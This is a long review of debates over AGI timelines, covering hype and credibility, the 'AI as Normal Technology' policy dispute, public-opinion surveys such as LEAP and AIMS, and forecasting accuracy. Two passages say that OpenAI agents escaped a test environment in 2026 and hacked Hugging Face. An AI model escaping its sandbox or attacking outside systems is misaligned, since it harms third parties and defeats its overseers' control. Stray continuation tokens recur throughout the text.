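In 2023, when prominent AI scientists and company heads warned the public about extinction, some people who shared their fear worried that the warnings had won attention too early. If dangerous AI was still more than a decade away, they argued, by 2028 people would have seen AI's ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and the panic of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the danger would then be reluctant to do so again, just as it was growing. They advised admitting that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and stressing that preparing for it would take a long time whenever it came.

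The usual answer is that even if AGI takes another thirty years, the next ten will bring impressive and sometimes harmful systems, so people will not remember the early warnings as foolish. The counterargument is that people who enjoy a useful product for ten years without a disaster may decide that it was never dangerous. So far events have favoured the first view. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and members of Congress planned a bill to ban superintelligence, so the warnings of 2023 do not seem to have made people stop listening. But people who gave specific dates for catastrophe can still lose credibility if those dates pass without one.

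AI researchers have lost credibility before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. A program with ten options at each step must consider 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead and ten billion to plan ten, so methods that worked on small problems failed on real ones. The council then cut its support for AI research.

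Overpromising was only part of the reason AI lost funding. American funding fell in the mid-1970s partly because Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military purpose. British funding returned after ten years, in 1983, when the government launched the Alvey Programme in response to Japan's plan for a new generation of intelligent computers. If the next loss of confidence also lasted ten years, and AGI arrived in that time, the false alarm would have done great harm.

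The comparison is loose, though, because Lighthill's readers were funders whom researchers had promised benefits, while the audience in 2023 was a public that researchers had warned of dangers. Funders withdraw their money when the promised benefits don't arrive, but people may still heed a new warning after an earlier one proved false.

The objection matters more if the alarm is more likely to be false. Suppose a campaign today would raise the chance that a government is ready for AI from 30% to 60% if AI comes early, but the embarrassment of a false alarm would lower that chance from 60% to 50% if AI comes late. The campaign gains 30 percentage points in one case and loses 10 in the other, so it is worth running if the chance of early arrival is above 25%. If the embarrassment lowered the chance of readiness by 30 points, the threshold would be 50%. Nobody has measured either effect, so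 these numbers only illustrate the dispute.

Warnings that name a date are the most likely to be proved wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. Campaigners can reduce the risk by saying that AGI might come soon and that preparing for it takes years. This warning is less exciting, but another year without AGI would not refute it.

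### Who gains from the forecasts

In the 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, described an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might bring AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. Taylor's broader argument was that projects attract more money when they promise results soon. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later committed about a billion euros to his Human Brain Project, but no human brain had been simulated by 2019.

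The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Someone who expects AGI to solve climate change can justify the emissions from data centres, and Eric Schmidt has reasoned in roughly this way. The promise that AGI is close also keeps investors paying for ever more computing power. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

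Ordinary hype usually ends when a product disappoints. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that hype about AGI doesn't end this way. It calls this "deep hype", a long-running promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would do, when it will come and how it would make money, so its promoters can always say that the real thing is still on its way. Promoters of a narrowly defined technology such as insulin can't say this, because everyone can see whether it works. The paper also says that promoters describe AGI as near when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant when someone asks for results.

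Some of the forecasts in the same paper are easier to check than this suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. People will be able to check whether AGI arrived by then, although one outcome cannot refute a 50% forecast. In September 2024 Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean early 2030 (2,000 days) or mid-2038 (5,000 days). Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, a forecast that no arrival date could refute. So the charge fits some promoters much better than others. Company leaders' record on nearer predictions is a better guide to their reliability than their motives are.

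A motive to exaggerate is a reason to trust a person's forecast less, but it doesn't make the forecast false. One check is to ask people who have less to gain. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier. These methods are not fully independent, because forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives and can make the same mistakes. The AI Now Institute points to a different survey, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers can hold both views without contradiction if they expect someone to find better approaches.

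The objection is also weaker against the safety campaigners than against the companies. The artist who wrote for Tech Policy Press thinks the evidence for AGI is flimsy, but describes the people worried about AI risk as well-meaning experts and not "cynics and frauds". Some of them have asked governments to restrict the industry, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to help it. People can also have financial reasons to promote doubt, as Baum feared the companies might.

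Regulators can act without first determining why AI companies warn about their products. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that people should not be satisfied with talk of economic growth from companies that call their products an existential risk. If the warnings are sincere, the products are dangerous and the companies need supervision, and if the warnings are marketing, officials need their own experts to tell them so.

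### Preparing for the wrong future

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures starts from how slowly people take up new tools. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and firms to use those products happen at different speeds. Electric generators took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower in dangerous settings. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

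If this is how AI will spread, the main risks come from people using it, and a plan to contain superintelligence may make those risks worse. The essay mainly criticizes nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences to build models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such policies leave everyone relying on models from fewer companies, so a flaw in one model endangers all its users, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. They also give fewer researchers the access they need for safety work.

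Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. For example, a criminal's request for a fraudulent email looks the same to an AI model as a request for ordinary marketing, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. An email filter, a browser warning or a trained employee can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message.

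The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but not of the dangers. He thinks AI is abnormal because it develops risky new abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that inspectors can control nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable bottleneck and adversaries can match the leading models within months. To hold back dangerous abilities for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which new models companies may release. The paper argues that these powers would probably expand, and gives the example of US export controls on encryption, a technology that later became the basis of online banking.

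Attackers don't need to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion protects jobs much better than it protects computers. Their reply relies on defenders having the same tools and using them well, but they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended and that the US government has done little about it. Resilience may be the better policy in principle, but a country that chooses it and then neglects it gets neither its protection nor that of the alternative.

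The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so they damaged an outside company before any customer had decided whether to trust them. This exposes another weak point in the 2025 essay, which held that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that a system with bad judgement would fail in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones.

Critics can reject the claim that AI is normal technology and still support Narayanan and Kapoor's policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on LessWrong, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the opposite reason, which is that AI is so unusual that defenders cannot safely slow down while attackers speed up.

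Readers often took the essay as a claim that AI was overrated. GPT-5's disappointing launch persuaded some people that the essay was right, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these people might not understand its thesis. The argument would apply however fast AI methods improved, because it was about what happens after they improve.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this more plainly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation, STABL. They called advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive. In their view, AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence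 would overcome every obstacle. They think people who want to protect existing professions and rules make the opposite mistake of treating today's institutions as fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues have changed their position most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and the need to plan for their aftermath. They now take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously enough to look for early warnings of it. They still doubt that it is close, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

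The new position also answers Morris's worry that moderates have no reason to hurry. Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They agree with the delay argument that society is unprepared, but disagree about what society should prepare for.

### Measures that are useful under either forecast

Some of that disagreement disappears when it comes to particular measures. Sarma and colleagues, in a review drafted largely by language models under human direction, separate investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from strategies that only make sense on certain timelines. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, tracking of AI's abilities and forums for international coordination. *AI as Normal Technology* has a similar list of "no regret" policies,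 which adds incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems. The overlap is encouraging, but the two lists aren't independent, since the review cites the essay and thanks Narayanan for feedback. The review also thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

| Measure | If advanced AI comes soon | If change takes decades |
|---|---|---|
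| Government experts who can test AI | Officials can find dangerous abilities before release | Officials can check ordinary products and companies' claims |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Give early warning that developers are losing control | Show how AI fails and how criminals use it |
| Stronger defences for hospitals, power grids and laboratories | Limit the damage from very capable attackers | Stop attackers who use ordinary tools |
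| Licences for models and bans on open weights | May keep dangerous systems in few hands | Concentrate power and deprive defenders of tools |
| Support for open models and more competition | May put dangerous systems beyond anyone's control | Spreads power and helps defenders |
| Waiting for job losses before expanding support | Help comes too late | Avoids paying for programmes nobody needs |

The first three measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right, but the value of the last three depends on which one is. Even the first three are useful only if they can be finished in time. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would be ready too late, as in the earlier example of a three-year project that AI overtakes. That favours quick steps, such as a reporting rule, over slow ones, such as a new agency.

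People's values also affect which policies they consider useful on any timeline. The RAND review lists support for American AI research and competitiveness among the policies that should continue regardless, but anyone who accepts Marcus's race objection would think this support could make every scenario more dangerous.

Some choices that seem to depend on the forecast can be made in stages. Enhanced unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will have nothing ready. A government can instead pass the laws and build the systems now, but start the extra payments only when wages or employment fall. If the layoffs never come, it will have spent relatively little.

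Governments can also decide in advance what would change their minds. The review suggests that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider when AI can independently complete software projects that would take a person several weeks, or when it automates more than half of AI research. A two-week project takes 80 hours at 40 hours a week, about three times METR's horizon of 27 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 80 hours around May 2027. Real projects might take AI longer to master, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Still, AI could meet the first condition before most current governments leave office.

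Open-weight models are the hardest case, because no measure satisfies both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously supporting openness for now and changing the policy if AI's trajectory changes. But a release is harder to reverse than a licensing law, because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments rarely give up such powers, and that the law would achieve only a few months' delay.

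## What surveys show about public expectations

The delay argument is based on the premise that much of the public expects slow progress. Whether surveys support that premise depends on the question asked. In 2026, a panel of Americans expected AI to master day-long software tasks seven years later than experts did. But in a 2023 survey, the median American expected AGI within two years.

### How far the public lags behind the experts

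The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, is the most thorough attempt to compare the public's expectations with those of specialists. Its organisers put questions each month to more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The organisers weight the group's answers to match the US population, but this cannot correct for engagement, so the answers probably reflect more thought than most Americans would give the questions.

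The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists forecast when an AI model would first succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

The groups' near-term forecasts were similar. When the round opened, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. One model passed 3 hours before the round closed. The groups disagreed more about later progress. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's two medians imply a doubling about every seven years. METR had measured a doubling about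 every seven months since 2019, at 50% success. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, to a doubling roughly every three years. These rates are rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

LEAP's panellists also rate how much AI will matter by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each panellist divides 100% of probability among the levels, and their score is the weighted average. Someone who gave levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each would score 7.5.

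| Group | Mean rating, summer 2025 | Mean rating, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |

Over nine months, the gap between the public's and superforecasters' ratings doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. This is LEAP's best evidence for the claim that the public isn't keeping up with AI progress. But the scale measures AI's effect on society, so someone who expects very capable models but slow adoption would also give a low rating.

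The public's lower expectations extend well beyond software. Across LEAP's first three rounds, in 2025, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and for more in 21%. For example, experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a German study, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71. The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. People who work on AI may expect a lot from it partly because they like it, so the public isn't necessarily wrong to expect less.

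### What Swedes expect

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found more outright doubt. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 of the 4,046 randomly chosen Swedish adults invited to the survey took part. They said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, in which period. While 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, the survey's version of AGI.

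Of the Swedes who answered, 13.1% expected AGI within ten years, 9.8% in 11 to 20 years and 5.4% later than that, while 71.6% said it would never happen. Among those who expected AGI, most expected it within 20 years and nearly half within ten. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which says that people projected AGI beyond 20 years.

More respondents (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do "all types of jobs". This is odd, because a superintelligent machine could presumably do most jobs. Some people may have taken "all types" strictly and thought of jobs such as hairdresser or priest. AI researchers also answer differently when asked about occupations. Their 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

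Fors Connolly and colleagues also looked for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis. They found three:

| Group | Share of respondents | Expect medical breakthroughs | Expect much better living standards | Expect mass unemployment | Expect democracy to deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 46.7% | 96% | 60% | 21% | 14% |
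| Ambivalents | 42.2% | 81% | 30% | 70% | 69% |
| Sceptics | 11.2% | 33% | 0% | 8% | 28% |

About one Swede in nine was a sceptic who doubted that AI would do much. Optimists were four times as numerous, and they resemble the people Morris places under normalcy, who find AI useful and expect no upheaval. Among optimists, 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of the ambivalents. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. If disbelief in drastic change does delay preparation in Sweden, it may do so mostly among educated people who like AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that the public's doubts could lead to too little investment in long-term safety, but they did not test this. They also sorted people into groups without using the AGI question, so the groups don't show who doubts AGI.

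### Americans who expected AGI in two years

The strongest evidence that the public expects fast progress comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 American adults guessed how many years away several kinds of AI were (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The median guess was two years for the first AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, which is sooner than most AI company heads would have predicted.

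ChatGPT was only months old at the time, but Americans had given short timelines before it existed. In a survey published in 2019, the public put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years at 54%, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The researchers defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This standard is demanding but easier to meet than the Swedish one, because it allows some exceptions and compares machines with a typical person.

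| Survey | Who answered | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, published 2019 | American public | Machines better than the median human at almost all economic tasks | 54% chance within ten years |
| AIMS, 2023 | 1,099 Americans from online panels | The first AGI, with no definition | Median of two years, leaving out "never" |
| Swedish survey, 2024 | 1,026 people from a random sample | AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% expected it, 13.1% within ten years |
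| LEAP, 2026 | Public panel of engaged participants, weighted | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median of 2037 |

### Why the answers clash

Much of the difference comes from how researchers counted people who said "never". Anthis and colleagues left them out of the AIMS medians. In Sweden most people said "never", so the median Swede expected no AGI. Leaving those people out moves the Swedish median to just over ten years. The same answers can therefore support a headline that the public thinks AGI is impossible or one that it expects AGI in the 2030s.

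The share of people who say "never" also depends on the options they have. In another AIMS round in 2023, respondents guessed how many years away sentient AI was, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering. They could give a number, say that it already existed or say that it would never come, and 10% chose "never". When asked separately whether AI could ever be sentient, this time with "not sure" as an option, 23.8% said it could not. More than one respondent in eight must have called sentient AI impossible in one answer but, in the other, estimated when it would arrive or said it already existed.

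Definitions also affect the answers. The AIMS respondents saw short explanations of "robots/AIs" and "large language models", but apparently none of AGI. They expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Many probably didn't know the term and took "general" AI to be something like an ordinary chatbot. The five-year median for human-level AI is easier to interpret and still much shorter than the Swedish or LEAP answers suggest.

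The samples differ too. AIMS used commercial online panels. People join these panels for rewards and some answer carelessly, although the researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check. The Swedish researchers invited people at random, but three quarters did not reply, and those with no interest in AI may have been the most likely to ignore the invitation. The surveys all asked different questions, so they cannot show that people grew more sceptical between 2023 and 2026.

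LEAP is the better evidence on whether the public expects slower progress than experts do, because all three groups answered the same question about a published test. It is weak evidence of when ordinary people expect AGI, since few of them will have had a view on eight-hour software tasks before the survey, and someone could expect that milestone in 2037 but a machine as intelligent as a human in 2030.

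### Fear of AI and complaints about its pace

Most polls ask whether people like AI, and their results on that are much more consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly and about 25% said the pace was about right. Seven months earlier, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% said too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% about right, while 16% were unsure. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% compared with 54%).

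People who say AI is moving too fast have usually noticed that it is moving, but they may still think poorly of the technology. A teacher may believe that chatbots are useless and that schools are adopting them too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a more revealing question, which compares AI's development with people's expectations. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as they had expected, and only 8% said slower. Both sides of the dispute can use this result, because about half the public had underestimated AI, by their own account, but had also noticed their mistake, which people in denial would be unlikely to do.

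*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 to see whether the wording of questions was causing the negative opinion of AI. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them volunteer. In every survey, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. When Pew first asked, in 2021, only about twice as many people were more concerned as were more excited.

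In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The same month, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development rather than stop it.

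A person who worries that AI will end humanity can hardly think it is trivial. The Swedish ambivalents were the most worried of the three groups and by far the most likely to expect superintelligence. Journalists and pollsters can unintentionally confuse dislike of AI with doubt about its abilities. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) calls Americans "deeply skeptical of AI", but its evidence is the majorities who think AI is advancing too quickly and the number who expect it to harm them or society. A reader looking for evidence of denial could easily mistake this scepticism about whether AI is good for people for scepticism about what AI can do.

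Among LEAP's groups, the public had the least favorable view of AI and expected the slowest progress. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. These group differences don't show whether the members of the public who were pessimistic about AI's effects were also the ones who expected slow progress. Some may have been pessimistic because they expected rapid progress.

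Questions about what AI can already do are a more direct test of capability denial because their answers can be checked now, unlike a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2060. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave people a list of abilities and asked whether AI already had each one, would have it within some number of years, or never would. AI already had some of these abilities, so anyone who answered "never" for those was mistaken. The institute concluded that many people recognised what AI could do. Americans are more divided when they compare AI's thinking with a person's. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that 30% thought AI was better at thinking than the average college professor and 29% thought it was worse. When the comparison was with the average high school student, AI had a 27-point lead. These results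 look more like uncertainty than a refusal to believe in AI, though "thinking" is vague enough for people to mean quite different things by it.

### Answers given with little thought

Many people polled about AI have no settled view. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. The rest still answer poll questions, but their answers may depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

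A YouGov poll of October 2025 shows what this can do. Respondents rated several predictions, one at a time, as likely or unlikely. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* lists the results:

- 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".
- 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can.
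- 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.
- 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

In the survey, 61% of respondents agreed that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% agreed that it would become too advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because an AI could escape human control without being more intelligent than people, but it seems more likely that many respondents agreed with whatever sounded plausible. Quoting only the 61% would suggest that Americans are in denial, while quoting only the 64% would suggest the opposite.

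Small changes in wording also change the results considerably. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 51.5% were concerned that AI specifically would. Quinnipiac's 73% was for the milder idea that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which many people could accept without expecting it to happen. The polls also differed in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

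Numerical answers can be even less stable. In one 2023 survey, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. With a "1 in X" format and examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Extinction is an extreme case, because people are bad at expressing very small probabilities. A question about dates should be less sensitive to format, but the gap is still a reason not to rely heavily on one median.

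Opt-in panels introduce careless or dishonest answers. Roser left such polls out of the comparison and cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, the figure was 3%. YouGov and AIMS both use opt-in panels, so any surprising result from a small minority of their respondents deserves some suspicion.

People may sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and still not treat it as a priority. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, about half the share who had thought AI likely to destroy humanity in the YouGov poll. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without putting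 AI in their top two. Some of them may have been thinking of a remote future or have felt that nothing could be done. Others probably had not considered what their answer meant. In any of these cases, widespread stated concern would not produce much demand for action.

### Forecasts of what other forecasters will say

LEAP's panellists think harder than most poll respondents, but one of its first questions caused a different confusion. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI would be a capable assistant that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it would write Pulitzer-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer by itself. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened by the end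 of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The organisers first published these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, but the experts were predicting what share of the panel would judge progress to be rapid or slow. An expert who is almost certain that progress will be moderate, and gives rapid progress perhaps a 2% chance, should still answer 20% if they expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The expert's own estimate of the chance can't be worked out from that answer. The organisers corrected the wording of their report in late 2025 after readers objected.

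One co-author of the report defended the design by saying that the organisers can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts, even though nobody can say objectively which scenario has come true. Critics also complained that there was no option below "slow", which already assumed a good deal of progress. A person who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose the same scenario as someone who expected steady improvement. The co-author replied that some panellists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

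The question about eight-hour software tasks has neither problem, because it concerns a measured result and a date. The AGI question in the eighth round only partly avoids these problems. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Experts gave a median probability of 80% that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Their median year for this agreement, if it happened, was 2050. These answers are probabilities and dates, but they concern when most of the panel will accept that AGI exists, which could be some years after it does.

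## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

People who expect AI to improve slowly are in denial only if the evidence shows that they are wrong. Nobody can check a forecast for 2037 yet, but forecasters also made many predictions about 2025 and 2026, and most of those can now be checked.

### A tournament held before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters had incentives to make accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

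Four of these concerned AI's results on tests. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chance that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

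| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Much the same improvement in language models led to all four surprises, so they were not independent. Both groups had considered that improvement unlikely, and the superforecasters had considered it less likely than the other group had.

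The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in climate technology as well as in AI, and in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. Their better record on AI therefore doesn't prove that they had more insight. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Educated members of the public did much worse, equivalent to the third percentile of participants.

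Superforecasters seem to have badly underestimated AI progress because they relied on a general expectation that things change slowly, which is usually correct but was not for AI. They had good reason to be accurate and no obvious reason to grieve over AI, so a member of the public who makes the same mistake is not necessarily in denial.

Forecasters in earlier contests also expected slower AI progress than occurred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and that experts underestimated it even more. A review published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament with prize money on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

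### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He joined the LEAP panel that August and made formal forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own predictions and other people's, and concluded that he had predicted slower progress than occurred.

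Todd's largest error was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

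Todd did better on time horizons. Most panellists expected a time horizon of about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but a model reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. (Todd's higher figure of 53% may come from a different set of problems, since the test changes over time.) But a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2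 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The improvement is real, but each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points, so the score makes it look larger than it was.

Todd says he forecast too little progress because of two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, which continued.

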